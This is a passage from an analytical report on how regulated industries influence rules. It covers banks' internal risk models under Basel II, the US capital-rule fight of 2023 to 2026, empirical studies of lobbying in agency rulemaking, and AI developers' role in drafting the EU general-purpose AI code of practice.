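|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the capital requirement. The lower estimates cut the requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5% to 17.5%. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates instead would have raised the capital required for all the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

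The gap appeared in every year up to 2012, and the same banks did not underestimate defaults on their other loans, so the recession of 2008 and 2009 does not explain it. The banks charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk. They understated the risk most when they had the most to gain, for instance when they were short of capital. The gap was also wider in the advanced version of the approach, which left more to the bank's judgment.

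Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Banks did not noticeably lower their default estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system. But by 2010, they had underestimated defaults on loans made in the year after the reform by about one percentage point more than on loans made in the year before it. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Their study covers company loans in one country, but they cite three other studies that support the findings in different settings.

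When a rule adopts a standard the firm writes itself, the firm's influence continues after officials have settled the text. Once the IIF had won the argument that banks' models should count, a bank could affect its own requirement whenever it built or adjusted a model, without asking anyone to amend the accord. Some American state laws on AI similarly hold developers to safety frameworks the developers write themselves. In the influence formula, the actual rule *r₁* can keep moving towards what the firm wants while its wording stays the same.

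Supervisors can limit this influence, and German supervisors held back models they were unsure about. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, so a small bias was hard to find. The benefits also reached any bank that could afford the models, whether or not it had lobbied for them. Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not.

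### The crisis of 2008 and Basel III

The financial crisis moved the debate over capital rules beyond regulators' closed meetings for a while. In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, ordered the Basel Committee to write stricter rules. Dallara complained that "political forces are driving the reform agenda". The resulting accord, Basel III, raised the minimum for the best kind of capital from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 7%, including a new buffer. It also added a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights, so banks cannot use their own models to lower the requirement.

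The IIF predicted that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut economic output in the main rich economies by 3.1% by 2015. An official study estimated that a similar rise would cut it by 0.38%. Lall counts Basel III as another failure, because regulators set the ratios low, postponed them and left the internal models in place. Commain (2022) points out that it also included demanding new tools that the industry had strongly opposed. The large banks kept their models but could no longer prevent a general increase in capital. In 2017 the committee agreed on the last part of Basel III, known to American bankers as the "endgame", which limited how far models could lower a bank's requirement.

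### American banks fight the endgame

In July 2023, a few months after several American banks failed, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies proposed rules to carry out the 2017 agreement. The plan came from Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision. The proposal went further than the international agreement in places and would have covered every bank with at least $100 billion in assets. Regulators estimated that it would raise the affected banks' required capital by 16% in total.

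Banks set out to stop the plan. Their associations ran television advertisements, some during football games, warning that it would make borrowing more expensive for ordinary people. Their comment letters argued that the agencies had relied on unpublished data, an argument that would also have been useful in a lawsuit. Some of Barr's colleagues had doubts too. In early 2024 Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor, told the US Chamber of Commerce that the plan needed "substantive changes", as The Wealth Advisor's *Even some Fed officials are now questioning Fed's new bank capital rules* reported. In March the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, told Congress to expect broad and material changes.

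In September 2024 Barr outlined a version that would raise requirements for the largest banks by 9%. The agencies had not formally proposed it when Donald Trump won the presidential election in November.

That December the Bank Policy Institute, a lobbying group for large banks, and other business groups sued the Fed over its annual stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a severe recession and affect how much capital they need. Their complaint said the Fed had adopted the tests in secret. The day before the suit, the Fed had announced that it would seek comments on making the tests more transparent, citing recent changes in the law as a reason. The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted final changes in September 2026. The threat of a lawsuit may have helped the banks more than the lawsuit itself.

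In 2025 Trump gave Barr's post to Bowman. Banks now had a sympathetic regulator and a chance to influence a new text before it was published. Bloomberg Law's *Banks Ready Fresh Push Against Tighter US Capital Rules* (2025) reported in July that executives from JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley planned to use a Fed conference to explain which changes they wanted. The agencies published the new proposals in March 2026, and the Fed's board approved them six to one, with Barr voting against. The figures below for the first two versions come from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), and those for the third come from ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026).

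| Version | Estimated change in required capital |
|---|---|
| Proposal of July 2023 | 16% increase across the affected banks |
| Outline of September 2024 | 9% increase for the largest banks |
| Proposals of March 2026 | 4.8% cut for the largest banks, 5.2% for large regional banks, 7.8% for smaller banks |

The 2026 proposals would also end the system under which the largest American banks calculate risk weights with their own models. This would be a smaller loss than the IIF's hard work for that system suggests. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* explains that these banks have to calculate their requirements with both the models and the standard weights, and then meet the stricter result. A model that understated risk therefore could not take an American bank below the standard requirement, although it could do so for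 a German bank.

In April 2026 Bowman asked the heads of large banks to support the proposals and stop requesting exemptions (Bloomberg Law, *Fed’s Bowman Cautions Wall Street CEOs Against Capital Gripes*, 2026). Some banks kept asking for exemptions. In a June letter, Bowman defended conversations with bank executives as "essential" to the job (Federal Reserve, 2026). Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, sued the Fed in September, arguing that Bowman's private talks with banks during an open consultation broke the Administrative Procedure Act (Price and Schroeder, *Washington nonprofit Better Markets sues Federal Reserve over capital rule overhaul*, 2026). In November the Fed asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules were not final (Perera, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*, 2026).

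On December 1 Bowman told Congress that the Fed should vote on the final rule by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). Banks still disliked a requirement to hold capital against 10% of unused credit lines, such as those on credit cards, even when the bank can cancel them at any time. But Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian news report, said that bankers no longer expected major changes to the text.

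### What drafting and fighting gained the banks

The fight looks like the greater success, since it began with a proposed 16% increase and seems likely to end with a cut of about 5%. But the banks' campaign can explain only part of that change. The proposed increase fell to 9% while Barr was still in charge, so the campaign probably deserves much of the credit, along with doubts inside the Fed. The change from an increase to a cut came after the election, and an official with Bowman's views would probably have wanted lower requirements even if the banks had stayed quiet.

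The campaign did help keep the 2023 plan from becoming final before the election, so Bowman had only a draft to replace rather than a final rule whose repeal opponents could have challenged in court. If the Democrats had kept the presidency, the banks would probably have ended up negotiating over the 9% version, and the campaign would now look like a partial success.

Basel II gave large banks a bigger advantage over their competitors, whereas the American proposals of 2026 would help banks of every size, and small ones the most. The large banks' gains from 2004 were also less secure than they seemed, because the financial crisis led regulators to raise minimum capital within a few years. The proposed American cuts have not yet been through a crisis or a change of president.

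The two episodes also began differently. In the late 1990s, when the economy was good, the IIF asked a committee that met in private for a change its members wanted. Its support for the new accord was largely sincere, and its members had little reason to fight. By July 2023 the agencies had already published a plan that most large banks disliked, so the best time to help with the drafting had passed. Two years later, while a new draft was being prepared, the same banks went back to the Fed with their requests. Banks that had helped to stop the 2023 plan therefore also helped to shape the 2026 text.

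## What studies of many rules at once have found

The fights over cigarettes, carbon and bank capital were long and public, which is partly why so many people have written about them. Most rules attract far less attention, and companies may behave differently when few people are watching. It is also hard to tell what caused the outcome in a single case. For example, the fate of the 2023 American bank capital plan could be explained by the banks' campaign against it or by the election that followed. Comparing many rules, written under different presidents and in good and bad economic years, reduces the effect of circumstances particular to one case.

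Studying many rules at once does not remove the selection problem, because companies still choose when to help and when to fight. Researchers who compare hundreds of rules also have to reduce each one to a few numbers. Most have counted contacts, comments or meetings, and a company can use any of these to improve a rule or to block it.

### Private talks before the draft

Agencies seldom keep a public record of whom they talk to before they propose a rule. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2012), Yackee therefore chose rules that began with an advance notice, a document in which an agency describes a problem, asks questions about it and invites written comments before drafting anything. People who talk to officials privately usually send a written comment too, in case they want to sue later, so a list of commenters is a fairly good list of people who may have had such conversations.

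Yackee's team studied 19 rules from seven US transport agencies, on subjects such as school bus safety and bridge inspections. The agencies finalized 12 of the rules and withdrew the other seven. The team sampled 230 of the 619 comments the agencies had received and tried to telephone the people who had submitted them, and 133 took part. Of the 126 who answered the question about private contact, 49 had been in touch with officials outside the comment process, mostly face to face.

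Coders read each advance notice and the draft rule or withdrawal that followed. They recorded whether the agency had moved towards more government involvement, towards less, or not at all, and rated what each commenter wanted on the same scale. A commenter counted as successful if the two matched. The probability of success was 0.58 for commenters with no private contact and 0.82 for those with some, after allowing for whether Congress had ordered the advance notice and whether the White House had reviewed the draft.

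These figures show the direction of a change, not its size. A company that asked an agency to drop five requirements and saw it drop one would count as a complete success. The starting figure of 0.58 is also high. In 68 of the 91 successes, someone wanted less regulation and the agency moved in that direction, as it often did for people who had never called.

Yackee also split the sample to see whether private contact helped people to shape rules or to stop them.

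| Rules | Participants | Probability of success without private contact | With private contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 126 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 12 that became final | 85 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 7 that the agencies withdrew | 41 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

The estimated effect is more than twice as large for the withdrawn rules, but the evidence is much weaker. Everyone who commented on a rule saw the same decision, so the 41 participants represent only seven withdrawals. Yackee calls the split results suggestive. An agency may also withdraw a rule because it has run out of money or interest, and those who lobbied against it will still count as winners.

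Even the main result has other possible explanations. People may call officials when they already know the officials agree with them. The survey took place after the agencies had decided, so winners may remember their phone calls better than losers do. The result is also not mainly about companies, since businesses made up 31% of those with private contact and government bodies, mostly state transport departments, made up 39%. Businesses gave their own influence the lowest rating of any group.

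The survey's closest measure of participation in drafting is a question about what respondents had given the agency. Those with private contact were 62% more likely to have supplied wording for the rule and 52% more likely to have supplied data or studies. Yackee did not test whether people who supplied wording were more successful than those who only complained. Respondents also reported whether they had gone to Congress or had used, or meant to use, the courts. Neither was clearly linked to success, but so few respondents reported either that the survey could easily have missed a real effect.

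### Ninety rules that industry could not avoid

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) found a much more lopsided picture in air pollution. It studied 90 EPA rules on toxic emissions from industries such as boat building and coke making. Congress had ordered the agency to write these rules by fixed deadlines, and environmental groups went to court to enforce them, so companies in these industries could be nearly certain that a rule was coming.

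The EPA logged many of its contacts with outsiders before it published a draft rule, although the law did not require it to. During that stage, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with the agency per rule, while public interest groups had 0.7. Companies exchanged another 86 messages per rule with the EPA in response to its formal requests for information. The agency often initiated contact because it had to find out what pollution controls each industry could use and what they cost.

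Some companies went much further than answering questions. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official who spent about nine months turning the company's internal practices into a 300-page draft regulation, which the company gave to the EPA before the agency had really begun work. "It had a tremendous impact," the official said. Lobbyists tend to believe their work has had an impact, but the EPA had more than 100 rules to write, each with a deadline, so it would at least have had a reason to read the draft.

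After the drafts came out, industry sent 81% of the comments and public interest groups 4%. Commenters raised about 22 significant issues per rule. The EPA made changes on about 13 of them, and 83% of those changes weakened the rule. The agency turned down about a third of requests to weaken a rule and more than half of requests to strengthen one. It also made more weakening changes to the rules that industry had commented on most.

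Nobody has the draft the EPA would have written without those 84 contacts, so the study can show who had access at the pre-proposal stage but not what they gained from it. For the comment stage, it counts every weakening change as a win for industry and cannot tell large changes from small ones. The coders also sometimes disagreed about how to classify changes.

An agency might also write a stricter draft than it wants so that it can make concessions later. Wagner and colleagues doubt this, because judges examine each objection separately and give an agency no credit for having compromised with an industry. That is a good reason not to make a whole rule stricter than intended, but an agency can still propose a tougher limit than it expects to keep on a particular point.

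Public interest groups did much better after the rules were final. Judges decided challenges to six of the 90 rules, and environmental groups won in five of those cases. A court could therefore undo a concession that a company had obtained from the agency. Companies also sued, sometimes over rules they had helped to prepare, and officials did not always resent it. One EPA official said a trade association that had sued over the official's own rule was "literally a pleasure" to work with. At least at the EPA, a company may be able to help with a rule and then sue over it without harming its relationship with the agency.

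These patterns may not hold at other agencies. In *Deliberative Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2021) followed 125 rules at the EPA, the workplace safety regulator and the communications regulator from the early 1980s to 2009. Participation before and after the comment period affected rules at all three, but the agencies dealt with outsiders so differently that the researchers warn against generalising from any one of them.

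### Written comments and White House review

The best-known study of the comment period is *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee. It covers almost 1,700 comments on 40 rules from four agencies, and the public never heard about most of those rules. Business interests sent more than 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but did not respond similarly to anyone else. Like the transport study, it measured only the direction of changes, so correcting an unworkable deadline could count as much as dropping a costly duty.

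More recent research suggests that comments are less powerful. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, used language models to break proposed EPA rules from 29 rulemakings into 12,243 individual duties, such as a deadline or a reporting requirement, and to match each duty with the comments that addressed it. The agency revised 69% of the duties that five or more people had commented on and 51.5% of the rest. Among duties in the same rulemaking, however, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Perhaps controversial rules attract more comments and also undergo more revision. Most of the duties that the EPA revised had drawn no comment at all.

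Opposing a duty did not seem to help either. The EPA revised 62% of the duties that at least one commenter had opposed and 68% of those that at least one had supported. But Fan and Yao measured whether a duty changed, not whether it changed as a commenter had asked. Industry's comments are also probably under-represented. More than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, the form that many organisations prefer. Attachments make up 1,634 of the 70,075 comments in the analysis.

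Agencies also answer many comments without acting on them. Fan and Yao describe research by Alexander Love (2026) on 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the rule's text. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper, reports that on rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They agreed most readily to requests for clearer wording. Legal objections received the most detailed replies but rarely led to a change of policy, which makes sense if both sides were preparing for a court case.

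The White House's review gives lobbyists another chance to influence a rule. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) examined more than 1,500 rules that went through final review between January 2005 and June 2011. They used software to compare the text that the agency sent to the White House with the text that the agency later published, ignoring differences in punctuation and order. Earlier studies relied on the White House's own record of whether a rule had changed, in which a corrected comma could count as a change. Because lobbyists do not pick rules at random, Haeder and Yackee first modelled which rules attracted lobbying and then estimated how lobbying was related to change.

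Rules changed more when groups had lobbied the White House about them. They also changed more when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Haeder and Yackee think White House officials treat lobbying as a sign of political trouble and find it easier to act when every group asks for the same thing, because granting the request then angers nobody. If they are right, an industry that is divided over a rule has less influence at the White House.

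These studies mainly measure how much text changed, which is a rough guide to importance. Replacing "must" with "may" in one sentence can be worth more to a company than a rewritten chapter. The measure also cannot show whether lobbyists got the change they asked for.

### The advantage of defending existing policy

Studies of agency rules suggest that organised business often gets changes it wants. But *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), a large study of lobbying in Washington, found that most lobbyists who wanted to change policy got nothing, and that having more money hardly helped. Frank Baumgartner, one of the two political scientists who developed the theory of venues, wrote it with four colleagues. They asked a sample of lobbyists which issue each had most recently worked on, which gave them 98 issues, from famous bills to obscure technical disputes. They interviewed more than 300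 people about who was on each side.

After four years, policy had not changed on 58 of the 98 issues. The side with more money won only about half the time. Having senior officials as allies predicted success much better than having more money did.

Baumgartner and colleagues do not conclude that money is useless. Existing policy reflects earlier fights, many of which wealthy groups won, so those groups often want only to keep what they have. Rich and poor organisations also frequently work on the same side, which narrows the gap in resources between the two sides. Groups may also spend most when they face strong opposition, which would partly hide any effect of their spending.

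Defenders of existing policy also have an advantage because a bill has to get through committees, both chambers and the president, and its opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages. Legislators have little time, so opponents who raise enough doubt about a proposal's cost may be able to block it without winning the argument.

The two sets of findings are compatible because they come from different samples. Baumgartner and colleagues mostly followed disputes in Congress, including those in which nothing happened. Most studies of agency rules cover only rules that an agency finished. Suppose companies oppose 100 possible rules and stop 60 of them. A researcher who studies the 40 finished rules will see only the cases the opponents lost, and will see other companies obtaining useful changes to the text. It will seem that companies gain influence only by helping, even though opposition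 stopped most of the rules.

Blocking a rule therefore seems to work best before the rule becomes likely, and shaping it seems to work best afterward. The air-pollution rules fit this pattern, since Congress had made them almost unavoidable and industry put enormous effort into the drafts. The 2009 carbon-trading bill also fits, since Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying by the expected losers had more effect than lobbying by the expected winners. Yackee's seven withdrawn transport rules fit too, because an agency that issues an advance notice has not committed to a rule.

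This explanation is an inference from separate studies. None of them measured how likely each rule was when companies chose what to do, which a proper test would require. Congress and agencies also differ in other ways. For example, an agency needs far fewer people to agree before it can act, so helping with drafting might give companies more influence there even if the threat of regulation were the same.

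Once a rule is adopted, the advantage shifts to those defending it. If a company has won an exemption in a statute, its critics have to get a bill through Congress to remove it, unless a court will strike the provision down. Gains in an agency's rule are less secure because a new administration can reopen the rule without going through Congress, as American carmakers and environmental groups have both discovered.

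### When the affected parties write the draft together

The closest thing to a direct comparison between helping to draft rules and fighting them comes from negotiated rulemaking, a procedure that Congress endorsed in a 1990 law. The agency brings together representatives of the companies, campaign groups and local governments that a rule would affect, and they try to agree on a draft. If they succeed, the agency normally publishes their text as its proposed rule and takes comments as usual. Participants generally promise not to oppose a rule that follows the agreement. Agencies write nearly all other rules in the ordinary way, so researchers can compare negotiated rules with ordinary ones.

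In *Assessing Consensus*, Cary Coglianese (1997) found little sign that negotiation produced rules faster or with fewer lawsuits, the benefits its supporters had expected. Federal agencies had completed only 35 negotiated rules by 1996. At the EPA, which had used the procedure more than most, negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, compared with about three years for its significant rules overall. Opponents had challenged six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court (50%), compared with 26% of its significant rules.

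Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped to devise the procedure, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000). He argued that Coglianese had measured the time wrongly and had included rules that the parties had not negotiated to the end. By his count, negotiated rules took about a third less time than ordinary ones. He also argued that the lawsuits against them were mostly narrow, or concerned points on which the EPA had departed from the parties' agreement. With a dozen rules, reclassifying two or three changes the averages a good deal, so neither count settles the matter. Even on Harter's account, taking part in the negotiations did not stop people from suing when the agency later changed the text.

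For *Regulatory Negotiation versus Conventional Rule Making* (2000), Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin interviewed people who had helped make eight negotiated EPA rules and six ordinary ones. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied with both the process and the final rule, and they thought they had learned more.

Satisfaction is weak evidence of influence. People who have spent months on a text tend to think well of it, and agencies choose negotiation for rules on which agreement looks possible. Neither the interviews nor the counts of lawsuits can show what a company would most like to know, whether negotiated rules cost it less than the rules the EPA would otherwise have written. Negotiation also includes the company's critics. A firm that can have dozens of private conversations with the agency, while public interest groups have hardly any, may well prefer those conversations to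 negotiation.

Evidence on drafting by a single interest comes from California, where legislators often introduce bills that an outside group has written or proposed. Committee staff name the group as the bill's sponsor, so researchers can identify these bills without searching for copied text. In *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), Mary Kroeger found that bills sponsored by a group were more likely to become law than other bills. The finished draft is a legislative subsidy in Hall and Deardorff's sense, and the group also brings people to lobby for the bill.

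Groups presumably also save their drafts for bills and legislators with good prospects, so the difference in success rates overstates the effect of drafting. Many sponsored bills also give the sponsor something it wants without imposing anything on it, as when a union writes a bill on overtime pay. A company that helps to write limits on its own conduct is in a different position. Kroeger's result is therefore better evidence that legislators value ready-made text than that regulated companies gain by supplying it.

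### Research on AI policy

Research on AI policy has so far described how companies seek influence more than it has measured the results. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen of the experts said that companies exerted influence by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned ordinary advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. They worried most that regulatory capture would leave the country with weak regulation or none. The interviews are now mainly of historical interest, because they took place before any American state had adopted a law on frontier developers. The experts described what they expected companies to do, and had few finished rules against which to test those expectations.

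Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI for influence over how legislators think. A Senate subcommittee held the hearings in 2023 and 2024 and heard 21 witnesses, many of them from technology companies. Leach identified three ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead it to protect American values. Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' qualifications. Sam Altman of OpenAI said at the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that existing systems could not do so. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among the technology's "enormously productive uses."

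Studies of comments and meetings miss this kind of influence, since a senator who thinks a pause in AI development is impossible will never draft a bill to impose one. But it is hard to show that the ideas came from the companies. Leach points out that an Nvidia executive and Senator Cory Booker both compared AI to a genie that had left its bottle, but Booker did so at the first hearing and the executive did not testify until the third. Praise for AI's benefits did not come only from companies, either. Stuart Russell, an academic who had publicly called for a pause, put the possible value of advanced AI at $14 quadrillion. Leach also did the coding alone and did not trace the ideas into any bill.

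The most detailed data come from *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026), which used a language model to extract the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Companies cited less than most other organisations did, although one theory of capture holds that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information that only they can produce. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from individual companies. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did.

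Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with companies speaking from experience and their associations making the legal case. An association can then lay the basis for a lawsuit while its members sound cooperative, though the citations alone cannot show that anyone planned this.

Counting citations probably understates how much evidence companies gave the agencies. Tran and colleagues removed reports that commenters had attached to their letters, and a developer that describes its own unpublished safety tests has nothing to cite. Companies that can arrange a meeting may also have less need to put their evidence in a public letter. Many of the 40 proposals and requests have not led to a regulation, so the researchers could not test whether comments with more evidence had more effect.

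## AI developers and the EU code of practice for general-purpose models

The European Union made its rules for AI developers binding before anyone had worked out the details. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began to apply a year later. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. According to *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, a European Commission notice reprinted by PubAffairs Bruxelles, these extra duties cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

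The code of practice details how developers can meet their duties, and signing it is voluntary. A developer that refuses to sign has to prove that its own methods are equally effective, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025). The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, though following the code does not guarantee compliance.

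Developers therefore could not escape regulation by defeating the code. They had already fought over the Act. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl, says that technology companies helped to weaken the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Both groups campaign against corporate influence on politics. In a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023, lawmakers left important safeguards to a voluntary code.

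Because the Commission wanted AI developers to sign the code, they still had bargaining power, unlike the opponents of Medicare in 1965. One civil-society participant expected the companies to get "enough to get them to sign".

### Who took part in the drafting

The Commission's AI Office, which also enforces the Act's rules on models, appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. Work began on 30 September 2024. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes nearly 1,000 participants in four working groups, who could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks. The experts produced drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July.

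Developers also met the chairs in separate workshops during each round of drafting. The European Commission justified this in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024) by saying that the code was mainly addressed to them. That is reasonable, since developers would have to run the tests and knew things about their models that outsiders did not. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Google thought it had too little access and complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers.

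Google was right about the numbers, but developers had much better opportunities to speak. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported list of workshop participants. About 350 other organisations could not attend the workshops. In the larger meetings, they had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and could respond to speakers only with emojis. The AI Office had promised to share the workshop minutes with everyone but had not done so, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources. Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

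Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement, which offered developers workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone.

Access seems to have become more unequal towards the end. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, of the think tank The Future Society, wrote in June 2025 that a few leading American companies had met privately with the Commission and had exclusive access to the latest text. After the code came out, several members of the European Parliament complained that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament had no say on significant late changes. Their letter appears in Andrews's *European Commission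 receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Another dispute concerned the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups prepared a complaint in May 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and another belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. The consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments, so they could affect the text only indirectly. The complaint has apparently had no public result. It was not among the Ombudsman's three open inquiries on AI in 2026 listed in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to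 EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

### How the text changed

The table compares earlier drafts with the final code on four points. The draft wording comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, except on outside assessment, where it comes from the Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*. The project belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta.

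| Provision | Earlier drafts | Final code | Who had asked for what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk in the second draft, optional in the third | Not on the list of risks that signatories must always assess, but they must look for other risks, including to fundamental rights | Google and Microsoft wanted it optional; civil-society groups wanted rights protected |
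| Outside assessment | Required in the third draft | Required, with exceptions | CCIA wanted it removed |
| Copyright in datasets from other sources | "Due diligence" in the second draft, "reasonable efforts" to get information in the third | No separate measure | Google and Microsoft objected to the duty; authors wanted a list of every work used |
| Information for the public | Some commitments that the final code lacks | Less public information | CCIA wanted trade secrets protected, but the origin of the late cuts is unclear |

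The change on discrimination is the easiest to connect to a request. Google and Microsoft used identical words in their lobbying papers to governments to ask for this risk to become optional, and it became optional in the third draft. That is strong evidence of influence, but the drafters also had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models, and much simpler software can also discriminate.

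The industry did less well on the rest of the list. The final code names four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. CCIA had complained that manipulation was too broad to assess in a model by itself, but the drafters kept it. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights.

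CCIA also failed to get outside assessment removed, although it argued that lawmakers had explicitly rejected the idea while negotiating the Act. The final code requires developers to have independent evaluators test a model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already been assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become a loophole if few qualified evaluators exist.

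Companies fought hardest over copyright. BusinessEurope, an employers' group, called it the "make or break" chapter in a paper. Google and Microsoft objected that having to check the copyright status of other people's datasets would reverse the burden of proof. *A Look Back At The Controversial Publication*, a summary by the law firm UGGC Avocats, lists five copyright measures in the final code, none of which requires such checks.

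Rights holders won some protections. Signatories may not bypass paywalls, must keep their web crawlers away from sites known for piracy and must give copyright owners a way to complain. According to CCIA, the final version made the provisions on complaints and on opting out of training worse for companies. Authors' groups did not get the list of individual works they needed to check whether a developer had used their members' books.

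The cuts in public information are much harder to trace. The members of Parliament said the Commission had allowed the cuts at the last minute. Developers had reportedly seen the full text by then and had an obvious interest in publishing less, but that doesn't show that they asked for them.

It is also unclear who wanted an exemption on energy use. The Act requires developers to keep information about the energy their models consume, but the code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of Parliament, had taken the matter to the Ombudsman. The Commission replied that it could judge the code only as a whole and could not correct individual parts. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain that position, according to the European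 Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If the Commission is right, a company that gets a helpful clause into a code has a good chance of keeping it, because officials would have to reject the whole code to remove it.

### How much of this was the companies' influence

The second draft is a poor guide to what the code would have been without lobbying. The experts were still collecting comments and may have expected to soften their text. Politics was also moving in the companies' favour. In February 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned in Paris that regulation could kill AI, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. The US mission to the EU later criticised the code in a letter to the Commission. The Commission had also made competitiveness a priority,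 and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden".

The companies may have prompted some of this pressure by asking Washington to press Brussels, a form of venue shifting, but the timing doesn't establish who asked for what. Developers probably influenced the provisions on discrimination and copyright, where their requests were specific and the drafters twice revised the text towards them. The evidence of influence is weaker on safety, where the drafters kept duties that the industry wanted removed.

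The safety chapter may give developers more influence after signing than they had during the drafting. Each signatory writes its own safety framework, including its criteria for deciding when a risk is acceptable. Basel II gave banks similar freedom by letting them estimate their own risks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from November 2026 that objected to this reliance on developers' own declarations. The letter's signers, who included safety groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

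### Who signed and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all three chapters of the code, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

Companies could sign the code without liking it. The trade association CCIA called the final version overly prescriptive and complained that signatories would carry a heavier burden than other developers, but its members Amazon and Google signed within weeks. CCIA's objections may have been partly bargaining, or preparation for later arguments about enforcement. They also let its members cooperate while the association criticized the code.

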